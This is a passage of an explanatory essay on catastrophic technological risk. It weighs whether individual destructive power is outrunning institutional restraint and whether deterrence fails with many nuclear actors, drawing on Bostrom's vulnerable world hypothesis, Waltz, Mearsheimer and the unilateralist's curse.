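# Individual technological power, institutional restraint and catastrophic risk in a world of many powers

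## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

For most of the time since 1945, researchers of catastrophic weapons studied which governments had nuclear weapons, how many they had, and what kept them from firing. The United States and the Soviet Union held the great majority of the warheads, and each faced retaliation from the other if it attacked. Newer research also covers biotechnology, drones and artificial intelligence, which small groups and individuals might misuse as well as governments. Its central concern is that technology increases the effect a single decision can have, and that police forces, laws and treaties are not keeping up.

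### Two claims

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about risks to civilisation, summarises the worry in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*. He argues that the nuclear age began with two superpowers and one catastrophic weapon. Eight or nine countries now have that weapon, and there are other catastrophic weapons, some cheap enough for non-state groups. Two parties could manage a stand-off, but with many parties a government under attack may not know whom to retaliate against.

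There are two claims in this, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

The claim about individual power is that technology increases what one person can do faster than institutions learn to restrain that power. In remarks collected by the website Sloww, Schmachtenberger says technology increases the "leverage" of individuals and small groups. The claim is about how fast power grows relative to restraint, so it could be true even if nobody outside a government can wreck civilisation today.

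The claim about many holders is that dangerous capabilities are harder to stabilise when many actors hold them than when two superpowers do. This could be true of weapons that only a large state can build.

A thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) helps distinguish the two. Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, since in a large enough population somebody will have the motive. The number of great powers would hardly matter, because two superpowers at peace would face this danger, and so would a single world government with an ordinary police force.

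A dozen governments that distrust one another could have the bomb even if it stayed as hard to make as it really is. If crises among the dozen are more likely to end in war than crises between two, the claim about many holders is true, even though no private citizen has gained any power. Bostrom describes a related case, "safe first strike", in which whichever state strikes first survives, so fear alone could drive ordinary leaders to attack. That danger can arise between just two states, so the case doesn't by itself support the claim about many holders. It does show that governments can become more dangerous to each other while individuals stay as weak as before.

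The claims can still be linked. A speaker in a Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) transcript thought a terrorist's nuclear bomb was unlikely to end civilisation on its own, but feared it could set off a much larger nuclear exchange between states. If that is right, a small group without the power to cause a catastrophe directly could still bring one about by starting a war between states that have that power.

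### Harm, deterrence and attribution

A *catastrophe*, by Bostrom's threshold, is an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of about eight billion people is 1.2 billion, so even the loss of a city of ten million would be less than a hundredth of that. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when the consequences become bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and he thinks that point comes well before extinction.

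*The gap* is the difference between the harm that individuals or small groups can cause with available technology and the amount of that harm institutions can prevent. In the world of the glass-and-battery bomb, the gap is enormous because no police force could confiscate every pane of glass.

*Deterrence by punishment* means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with unacceptable retaliation, as when a government threatens to destroy an enemy's capital if its own is destroyed. *Deterrence by denial* means preventing an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, which was the purpose of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications facing Germany before the Second World War. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) draws the same distinction but uses "deterrence" only for punishment and calls denial dissuasion by defence, so his argument that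 deterrence works is about punishment alone. Punishment works only if the attacker minds being punished, while denial can also stop an attacker who does not.

A *second-strike capability* consists of forces that can survive a first attack and still retaliate. In *Weapons of Mass Destruction and World Politics*, lecture notes for a 2018 MIT course, Van Evera gives the example of the American Polaris submarines of the 1960s to 1980s, which could hide in the ocean and had missiles that could reach an attacker's cities. The size of an arsenal also matters, because a first strike that destroys 99 per cent of its targets leaves a hundred warheads out of 10,000 but probably none out of fifty. A small, exposed arsenal may therefore tempt an enemy to try a disarming attack that would look hopeless against a large one.

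*Mutual assured destruction* (MAD) is the condition in which each of two sides can destroy the other with a second strike. Nuclear strategists widely hold that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached it by the mid-1960s. MAD need not be anybody's policy. According to Van Evera, both superpowers tried to escape it, but the technology prevented them from doing so.

*Attribution* means finding out who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to respond. A pathogen released quietly in an airport lacks what Van Evera calls the "return address" of a missile fired from a country's own territory. He lists six conditions under which nuclear weapons keep the peace. Two are about attribution. The holders must control a territory, and they must be unable to anonymously use the weapons or pass them on. The other four are that holders care about casualties, do not value conquest too highly,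 see their surroundings fairly accurately, and have the industry to build large, secure arsenals. He thinks that if the conditions fail, the weapons stop keeping the peace and become a cause of war.

*Proliferation* here means the spread of a weapon or capability to new holders, as when North Korea acquired the bomb. It does not include the growth of an existing arsenal. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China's arsenal grew from around 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025, but this created no new nuclear state. Specialists often call such growth "vertical proliferation", which is why Waltz preferred the word "spread" for new holders.

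### Three ways of counting actors

People on every side of the debate talk about a world with "more actors", which can mean more great powers, more nuclear-armed states, or more actors able to cause a catastrophe. Great powers are states with the combined economic, military and political weight to act across the globe. A world with two of them is *bipolar*, and one with three or more is *multipolar*. Nuclear-armed states include much smaller countries, and an actor able to cause a catastrophe could be as small as a laboratory team or one person.

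These numbers can differ widely, as they did in 1980. The world had two superpowers and, by Waltz's count, about seven nuclear states, including India and Israel. He still called the world bipolar because no third state's capabilities were comparable to the superpowers'. No one outside government was known to have a nuclear weapon, and Bostrom wrote in 2019 that, as far as anyone believes, no one outside government ever had. Some of the seven nuclear states may not have been able to cause a catastrophe. A small arsenal can kill millions of people and still fall far short of killing 15 per cent of humanity, so the number of states able to do that alone may have been as low as two.

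The counts can also change independently. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, two more than in Waltz's count, but Kristensen and Korda attribute almost 86 per cent of all warheads to Russia and the United States, so destructive power is not evenly spread. If a simple recipe for a very lethal and contagious pathogen became public, the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe could jump into the thousands while the other two counts stayed the same.

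Schmachtenberger's argument moves in a few sentences from superpowers to nuclear countries to groups without a state. He may be right about each step, but the steps need different evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight an open war between the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 and the end of the Cold War in 1991. That is some evidence about how governments behave when they could lose their cities, but very little evidence about how a sect with a rented laboratory would behave.

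### Three kinds of restraint

A material bottleneck restrains sane and deranged people alike, because an ingredient, machine or facility they need is scarce or very hard to make.

Law and policing within states act on individuals. Bostrom's examples for biology include background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. But states cannot currently watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law.

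Deterrence and treaties work between states. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons prohibit their development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that such agreements matter even when some parties violate them. According to that paper, only Syria had recently claimed to possess biological weapons. Treaties can also lapse. New START, the 2010 agreement that limited American and Russian strategic arms, expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it.

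Bostrom treats weak policing within states and weak governance between them as separate problems, because solving one does not solve the other. A government that could see everything its citizens did would still have to worry about a rival's first strike. A perfect treaty among governments would not stop a citizen who could make a bomb from glass and a battery.

The difficulty of obtaining the necessary material has done much to limit who can build nuclear weapons. A bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. The most common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A weapon takes several kilograms of one or the other, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers want. Because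 uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the rest, separating it requires long chains of centrifuges or, in a few older plants, gaseous diffusion. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and operators must then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. It makes up roughly 1 per cent of the spent fuel from light-water reactors and 0.4 per cent of that from heavy-water reactors.

Few organisations can do this. The tables accompanying Kristensen and Korda's chapter list significant enrichment plants in only 14 countries, some of them idle or of uncertain status. They list plutonium extraction plants in ten, though Britain has shut its plants down and Japan has not yet started its own. North Korea, with the resources of a whole state, has an estimated 40 kilograms of separated plutonium left after using some in tests. It is hard to imagine a private group doing as well in secret.

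The bottleneck also helps the other restraints. An enrichment plant is large and fixed in place, so inspectors can visit it and enemies can bomb it, as Israel and the United States did when they attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in early 2026. Biology offers no comparable target for inspection or attack. Van Evera points out that biological weapons are far cheaper to make than nuclear weapons, and that no clear signature distinguishes a weapons programme from peaceful research. He therefore thinks an effective ban is probably impossible to devise.

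Even for nuclear weapons, the protection has limits. The difficulty of producing fissile material does not prevent its theft, so existing stocks have to be guarded. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, puts the world stock at about 1,810 tonnes, of which 1,240 are highly enriched uranium and 570 are separated plutonium. A bomb needs a minute fraction of that. Production could also become easier. Bostrom would discourage research on separating uranium with lasers, because it could lead to a method that used less energy or a smaller plant. He considers it lucky that production is so difficult, and there is no general reason to expect the same luck with the next destructive technology.

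### Four positions and what divides them

Schmachtenberger holds that many states and small groups are gaining catastrophic power, and that the old methods cannot restrain them. Bostrom leaves open whether such a danger lies ahead, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. Waltz holds that nuclear weapons make governments cautious, so their slow spread to more states can be stable. Others think the power of individuals is overstated. Lex Fridman, for example, suggests to Schmachtenberger that people competent enough to kill on a huge scale seldom want to. Still others see stronger control as a danger in itself, and Bostrom acknowledges that more policing and global governance have "very serious potential downsides".

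These four views address different questions. Waltz was writing about governments, so someone could agree with him entirely and still worry about what a lone biologist might do. Someone could also consistently believe that individuals are becoming dangerously powerful and that a state able to stop all of them would be worse.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about how much harm a small group can do with what it can actually obtain and operate, and whether tools such as AI are changing that faster than defences improve. They also disagree about how often people with the skill to cause mass destruction want to do so. Schmachtenberger grants that the skill and the wish are separate to some degree, but argues that in a very large population a few exceptions are enough. The disputes about states are over whether new nuclear powers build forces that can survive a first strike,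 whether a victim could identify its attacker among many suspects, and how much of the peace since 1945 was due to deterrence and how much to luck. There is also the question of whether governments with sweeping powers to prevent catastrophe would use them only for that.

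## The case that individual power is outrunning restraint

### More power without better judgement

In an interview on the Future Thinkers podcast, Schmachtenberger argues that most powerful new technologies increase the effects of our choices without improving the choices themselves. For example, a gene-editing kit lets someone change living things in ways a farmer could never achieve through breeding, but it doesn't make that person any wiser.

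He has two reasons to expect judgement to lag behind. Competing countries and companies gain by hiding what they know and misleading their rivals, so better communications technology spreads deception along with information. Competition also rewards force. Peoples who chose not to arm themselves tended to lose to those who did, so military power keeps growing even when few people want it to.

Whether judgement is lagging is difficult to test, because nobody has an agreed measure of how good a society's choices are. Schmachtenberger's emphasis on "exponential" technology also matters less than it seems to, since the gap would widen even if power doubled every fifty years and restraint every hundred. Nor does restraint have to come from wisdom, since a locked laboratory keeps people out whether or not they are wise. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that locks, police and treaties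 are improving too slowly. Other writers have tried to support that claim for particular technologies.

In *The world in 2050 and beyond*, the British astronomer Martin Rees (2014) writes that an H-bomb is hard to build in secret, but he expects that millions of people will one day be able to misuse biotechnology, as they can already misuse computers. He warns that foolish individuals will then be able to cause harm worldwide. In 2012, researchers in Wisconsin and at Erasmus University in the Netherlands showed that it was surprisingly easy to make an influenza virus both virulent and transmissible. In the Asilomar Declaration of the 1970s, biologists called for a pause on some genetic experiments, but the research community is now far larger, more international and under more commercial pressure. Rees thinks governments could no more enforce biological rules worldwide than they can enforce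 drug laws.

Rees fears an ecological fanatic who believes that the planet has a few billion people too many. Such a person would not mind being unable to predict whom a contagious disease will kill. That unpredictability gives a group with definite political aims reason to avoid using one, so he doesn't expect the usual terrorists to be the problem. If he is right, counting terrorist organisations gives little idea of the danger.

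Rees also thinks modern societies are fragile. English villages kept functioning when the Black Death halved their populations, but he expects a modern society could break down once its hospitals overflowed, with well under 1 per cent of people dead. Covid-19 has since overwhelmed hospitals in many places without causing a general breakdown, so he probably underestimated how much strain societies can bear. His larger worry, on which he later bet against the psychologist Steven Pinker, doesn't depend on this point.

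Fourteen years before Rees's lecture, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) how the material bottleneck might disappear. He noted that nuclear weapons had needed closely protected information as well as rare materials, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had also tended to be large. He thought that with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, knowledge alone would be enough, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Anyone can copy an idea, and companies were developing these technologies for profit, so governments could not keep them inside secret laboratories as they had with the bomb.

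Joy worried most about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, while an engineered organism can make more of itself, so the harm it does doesn't depend on how much the attacker can build. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years, and Joy thought we were lucky that he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

Some of Joy's forecasts were wrong. He thought the breakthrough that would lead to molecular "assemblers", machines able to build almost anything from individual molecules, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not come. "Knowledge alone" was an exaggeration for biology too, because an attacker still needs equipment and practice. But his point about self-replication still holds, because it doesn't depend on his timetable. He wanted governments and scientists to give up the most dangerous new technologies, as the United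 States had given up biological weapons. By his account, it did so partly because it realised that others could easily copy the weapons once somebody had done the hard work of creating them.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to special care, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

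His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose the act.
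- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the *apocalyptic residual*. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The one-in-a-million estimate is a judgement about how much people vary, not a measurement.

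Ordinary precautions might fail against such people, as Bostrom's example of the bomb made from glass, metal and a battery shows. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the easy method and wants to keep it secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard has to explain the danger, which spreads the idea. If he doesn't explain, few will listen. Even if he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, students and dismissed professors would wonder what the ban was hiding, and some would work it out. Once the secret was out and a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support very harsh measures, but by then thousands of people might know the method.

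Bostrom calls this case a *Type-1 vulnerability*. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. A technology can qualify by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Bostrom thinks a technology that let five semi-skilled people build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year might not qualify, because most cities would probably escape. If the same group could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He cites al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo as groups that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

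The danger can end if people find an affordable protection, and it may never begin if they find one before the dangerous technology arrives. Bostrom therefore wants researchers to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He doubts that this would be enough against every "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and argues that protecting against them in general would require far stronger surveillance and global governance.

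He calls the hypothesis an open question. The thought experiment about an easily made bomb can't settle it, because real nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, and it gives no estimate of how likely the next invention is to be worse.

### The argument as arithmetic

These writers are all making claims about the parts of one calculation:

*catastrophes per year = capable actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody stops it × share of attempts that nobody stops*

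Here, a "capable actor" is a person or group that could carry out the whole attack, not just someone who has read how to do it. The following numbers are invented to show how the parts interact.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 100 | 10,000 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Attempts per year in total | 0.01 | 1 |
| Chance of success if nobody intervenes | 10% | 10% |
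| Attempts intercepted | 90% | 99% |
| Attempts not intercepted | 10% | 1% |
| Catastrophes per year | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Suppose a catastrophe happens about once in 10,000 years. Technology then makes a hundred times as many actors capable of causing one, while the share of attempts that get past the authorities falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. The risk still rises tenfold, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century goes from about 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

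To keep the risk where it was, the authorities would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts. If nothing else changes, the share of attempts that get through must shrink as fast as the number of capable actors grows. If that number doubles every five years, the share has to halve every five years. Each halving is probably harder than the last, because the plotters who still get through have beaten every earlier improvement.

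A police force could therefore have its best record in the year when the danger was greatest. But vaccines and better air filters could also lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and controls on materials could reduce the number of capable actors. The argument that individual power is outrunning restraint holds only if interception and these other measures together are falling behind.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) offers a simpler version with two quantities. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the chance that each of them uses it in a given year. The probability that civilisation survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*) raised to the power *E* × *y*, and the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by *E* × *P*. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at roughly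 two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he counted scientists who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000.

If each of those scientists had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median survival time would be about 39 years. At one in a hundred million, it would be about 390 years. Sotos estimates decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for this probability.

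That forecast deserves little weight. The 180,000 are people who might be able to use a civilisation-ending genetic technique that nobody has yet described, and publishing five papers on genetics is no evidence that someone could make a weapon and deliver it worldwide. Sotos's result shows how quickly the danger would grow if such a technique appeared and ordinary specialists could use it, but not that one is coming. He also treats better defences as a reduction in *E*, with no separate term for interception, so his model can't show whether restraint is keeping pace with power.

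### How far to trust the arithmetic

The most uncertain number is how often a capable actor makes an attempt. The table assumes one attempt per 10,000 actor-years, but nobody has measured the true rate. Bostrom's figure of one in a million implies a much lower rate. If one person in a million would make a single attempt during fifty years of adult life, 10,000 capable people would make one attempt about every 5,000 years, or one per 50 million person-years. The risk would still rise tenfold, as in the table, but from a negligible level. Five million capable people would make an attempt about every ten years, so the risk depends heavily on whether access spreads to millions, as Rees expects.

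The table also holds motives constant as access widens, but motives could change in either direction. The first people able to use a dangerous technique would probably be specialists in a few laboratories, where employers can screen them. Later, someone might learn the technique in order to do harm, and in Sotos's model a single capable person who is certain to act ends civilisation at once. Bostrom also expects that a first attack could give others the idea.

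There are also reasons to expect fewer attempts. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), terrorist groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid catastrophic violence, because they depend on that population for recruits and money. The paper also concludes that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism, while material and organisational barriers remain. If so, AI could greatly increase the number of people who know how to carry out an attack, but add far fewer who are able to do it. However, the paper predicts that wars among lesser powers will produce more radicalised people with operational experience, so the number of attempts may depend as much on politics as on technology.

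Multiplying the terms gives an average, which doesn't show how the attempts depend on one another. In the table's later period, about one catastrophe is expected per thousand years. If each attempt has its own separate 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 63 per cent. But if all the attackers rely on the same published recipe, and the 10 per cent is the chance that the recipe works at all, there is a 90 per cent chance that no catastrophe ever happens and a 10 per cent chance that one is expected every century. The average is the same in both cases. Long periods without an attack are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem, since a single working recipe could change the rate for everyone.

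The table also treats every successful attack as equally bad, although real attacks would vary in severity. Wider access might mostly add clumsy attackers who kill dozens, so the number of attacks could rise with little change in the risk of a catastrophe. How researchers define the disaster can matter just as much. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper, in which ten billion people each have a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills half the population. Humanity lasts 8,000 years on average in this model, but there would be about a thousand releases in the first year, so by Bostrom's threshold the catastrophe would come almost at once. Humanity would presumably spend the 8,000 years as a tiny surviving population, with correspondingly few attackers.

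Severity also explains why Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to attack, would reduce the danger from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. In the table, halving their number would halve the risk. But we don't know whether devastating civilisation with some future invention would take one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand. If one is enough, having four thousand willing people is about as bad as having eight thousand. Halving the number helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

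*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a reason to think that institutions could keep up. Large organisations usually get a new capability before small ones because they have more resources, and in the paper's simple model they keep that head start as science advances. If the number of capabilities grew by 3 per cent a year and large organisations stayed twenty years ahead, they would always have about 1.8 times as many as small groups. A health agency might therefore have two decades to study a technique before a lone attacker could use it. The paper also points out that an attacker would struggle to recruit skilled people, since most people do not want to cause mass death. But the head start protects people only if someone uses it to build defences, and small groups would still be acquiring more dangerous techniques during that time.

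### Accidents and the unilateralist's curse

Schmachtenberger, Joy and Rees all count accidents as part of the danger. Rees calls biological accidents "bioerror", and Sotos cites a pandemic in the late 1970s that came from an organism preserved in a laboratory. Unlike the risk of attacks, the risk of accidents depends on how many people use the technology for any purpose, and police can't prevent accidents by looking for plots. If twice as many laboratories handle dangerous viruses, each has to halve its risk of an accident to keep the total risk the same.

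Expertise doesn't remove this danger. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They thought only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom thinks we may count ourselves lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

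A deliberate, well-meant act can also do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences, but it could also help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. Nobody in the group is malicious or selfish, but any member can reveal the discovery alone, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone.

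In their model, each of *N* people can take some action on their own, and each wants to take it only if it would benefit everyone. The action's true value is *V*, which nobody knows. Each person estimates *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative and *p* is the chance that one person wrongly judges it to be positive, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

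Suppose that *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person makes the mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. Adding people makes it more likely that someone's error is large enough to cause the mistake, even though nobody's judgement has become worse and nobody is biased towards acting.

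Bostrom and colleagues give several real examples. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released a few imported rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was sustaining the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues are unsure whether that decision was wrong.

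The same mathematics applies when any one member of a group can block something good. A treaty that every signatory must ratify fails if a single government misjudges it. More actors can therefore lead to both more reckless releases and fewer agreements to prevent them, even if every actor means well.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or leave the decision to the group. In one version of the model with four people, each should act only if their own estimate of the benefit is above 1, whereas someone deciding alone would need only an estimate above zero. Some institutions already work roughly this way. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), describes a group of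 scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous information after critics said that two published studies could help people make biological weapons. Such screening doesn't require surveillance of the public, but it can't stop a scientist from posting the same results online.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle, noting that even the principle's proponents concede that the historical record does not support it. A rule of waiting for agreement would also have stopped people who were right when their colleagues were wrong. In the model, having more people able to take a beneficial action helps, because somebody will probably take it even if others are too cautious. The case for deferring to the group is therefore much stronger when someone wants to publish the recipe for a lethal virus, which nobody can take back, than when they want to run an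 experiment whose effects can be undone.

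## The case that many armed actors are harder to deter than two

A government that threatens to retaliate wants its rivals to decide that attacking would leave them worse off. Whether they do depends on several conditions, which fail at different points as the number of armed actors grows. Some become harder to meet when there is a third great power, and others when there is a ninth nuclear state. Almost no threat of punishment would deter thousands of people with a lethal pathogen.

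### What a threat of punishment requires

Five things matter most:

- The victim can find out who attacked.
- The attacker has something to lose, and cares about losing it.
- Enough of the victim's weapons survive the attack to inflict that loss.
- Leaders control their weapons firmly, so that nobody fires them by accident or without orders, and an order to retaliate still gets through after an attack.
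- Each side knows what the other will fight over, and they can talk during a crisis.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually met these conditions fairly well. Both had cities to lose and, by the mid-1960s, forces that could survive a surprise attack. If a nuclear missile had hit Chicago, most people would have assumed that the Soviet Union fired it.

The United States and the Soviet Union took years to learn to understand each other. In *Back to the Future*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (1990) blames the serious crises of the early Cold War partly on the lack of agreed rules. By his account, Europe had no East-West crisis after 1963, by which time the superpowers were working out what each would tolerate. For example, neither would secretly move large nuclear forces close to the other's territory, and each accepted the other's reconnaissance satellites. In *Tripolar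 Instability*, Litwak (2023) adds that the arms treaties of the 1970s gave them a shared history of managing their rivalry.

A third great power mainly weakens this last condition, because it has no such history with the others. Defense.info's *The Second Nuclear Age Arrives* (2025) presents the strategist Paul Bracken's view that crisis management is among the greatest dangers of a world with several nuclear powers, since Washington and Moscow needed decades to develop back channels and a sense of how a conflict might escalate. Attribution also becomes a little harder, because a missile from a submarine in the Pacific or an attack on American early-warning satellites could be Russian or Chinese. But a third great power still has cities to lose, and it can afford to protect its weapons.

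With nine nuclear states instead of two, it also becomes doubtful that every state has firm command of its forces and that those forces could survive an attack. Mearsheimer explains that smaller European states would struggle to protect a nuclear force because they could not afford many missiles and lacked the space to keep them moving. Some had no coast from which to send submarines, and their neighbours were so close that they would get little warning of an attack. They might also lack the money for secure command systems. These problems don't affect all nine of today's nuclear states equally. France, for example, has missile submarines.

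More states also means more chances for a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each nuclear state has a one in a thousand chance per year of firing a weapon by accident or without authority. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one such launch is about 10 per cent with two states and 36 per cent with nine. However, the number of states is a crude measure of this risk, because a superpower with thousands of warheads on alert has many more weapons to lose control of than a small state that stores a few dozen in bunkers.

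Threatening punishment mostly stops working when there are thousands of actors, including groups that hold no territory. The victim's submarines would survive an attack by such a group but would have no city to target. The attackers might be impossible to identify, and some, part of what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would accept their own deaths. A government could still threaten states that shelter or supply such groups, but only if it could trace the connection. Otherwise it would have to rely on denial, which means keeping dangerous materials out of reach or making attacks less harmful.

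### Why Waltz preferred two great powers

Waltz thought that two great powers were safer than several. He is best known for arguing that the slow spread of nuclear weapons could be stable, but he expected new nuclear states to leave the world bipolar.

His main reason is that two great powers know where the danger comes from. Each watches the other, and because no third state can act on a world scale, neither can leave a problem for somebody else to solve. With several great powers, a government may be unsure which of them threatens it, and those that see a threat may each wait for another to respond. Waltz thinks this unclear responsibility is especially dangerous because the great powers are more evenly matched when there are several, so small changes in strength matter more.

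He also argues that superpowers depend on their own strength, while the great powers of earlier periods depended on allies. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending, and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's, with West Germany next at 11.5 per cent. Losing an ally would therefore have changed the balance much less than in 1914. A government can count its own tanks and missiles more reliably than it can predict whether an ally will fight.

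According to Mearsheimer, the central theme of Waltz's *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) is that states misjudge coalitions. A state may go to war because it underestimates how many others will oppose it, or because it expects help that never comes. Waltz still held in *Structural Realism After the Cold War* (2000) that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of great powers grows.

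The calm he describes was between the superpowers. Litwak recalls that Cold War strategists worried about the "stability-instability paradox", in which a nuclear stalemate can encourage rivals to compete through smaller wars elsewhere. The superpowers backed opposite sides in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the fighting killed huge numbers of people. Waltz argues that two great powers treat every event in the world as their concern, which helps explain why the superpowers got involved in such places.

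### Mearsheimer's forecast for Europe

Mearsheimer applied this reasoning to a future in which the Soviet Union withdrew from Eastern Europe, American and British troops left Germany, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact dissolved in all but name. Europe's major powers would then be Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy. He expected major crises and wars to become much more likely than during the Cold War, though probably less likely than between 1900 and 1945.

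One danger he saw was that states could gang up on a victim. Germany joined Poland and Hungary in dividing Czechoslovakia, and then joined the Soviet Union in dividing Poland. When two blocs cover nearly the whole continent, an aggressor has few unprotected states to attack, and its only possible partner is its main enemy.

Another danger was that the states threatened by an aggressor would fail to combine against it. In the 1930s Britain and France each tried to leave the burden of containing Germany to the other. The Soviet Union made a pact with Hitler in 1939, hoping his armies would get stuck in a long war in the west. A bystander can gain from such a war, because both sides come out weaker. But France fell within weeks in 1940, and a year later the Soviet Union faced a German army that controlled most of the continent.

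Mearsheimer's remedy was for Germany to acquire its own secure nuclear force, with help from the existing nuclear powers, and for nuclear weapons to spread no further. He doubted that governments would manage this well, because a state would probably decide to build the bomb only during a crisis, when its enemies would have the strongest reason to attack before it finished.

The forecast never had a proper test, because NATO survived and expanded, American troops stayed, and Germany did not build nuclear weapons. Wars in Yugoslavia and Ukraine have since made his pessimism look less strange, but they happened in a Europe very different from the one he described.

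Earlier history doesn't settle the matter either. Mearsheimer admits that no study offers conclusive evidence and that his case rests mainly on deduction. Bipolarity, rough military equality between the two leading powers and nuclear weapons all arrived in Europe within a few years of each other, so the peace that followed can't show how much each contributed. Two-power rivalries between Athens and Sparta, and later Rome and Carthage, led to terrible wars. Europe had several great powers when it avoided major war from 1815 to 1853 and again from 1871 to 1914, periods almost as long as the Cold War. Mearsheimer attributes the peace in those periods to the absence of a state strong enough to hope to dominate the rest. If he is right, military equality may matter as much as the number of powers.

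There is also a respectable argument for the opposite view. Where several powers compete, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on the next, so lasting hostility is less likely. A government with four rivals to watch also can't put all its effort into an arms race with one of them. Shifting partnerships could plausibly both limit hostility and cause the miscalculation that Mearsheimer attributes to them, and reasoning alone can't establish which effect is larger.

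### Counting pairs and coalitions

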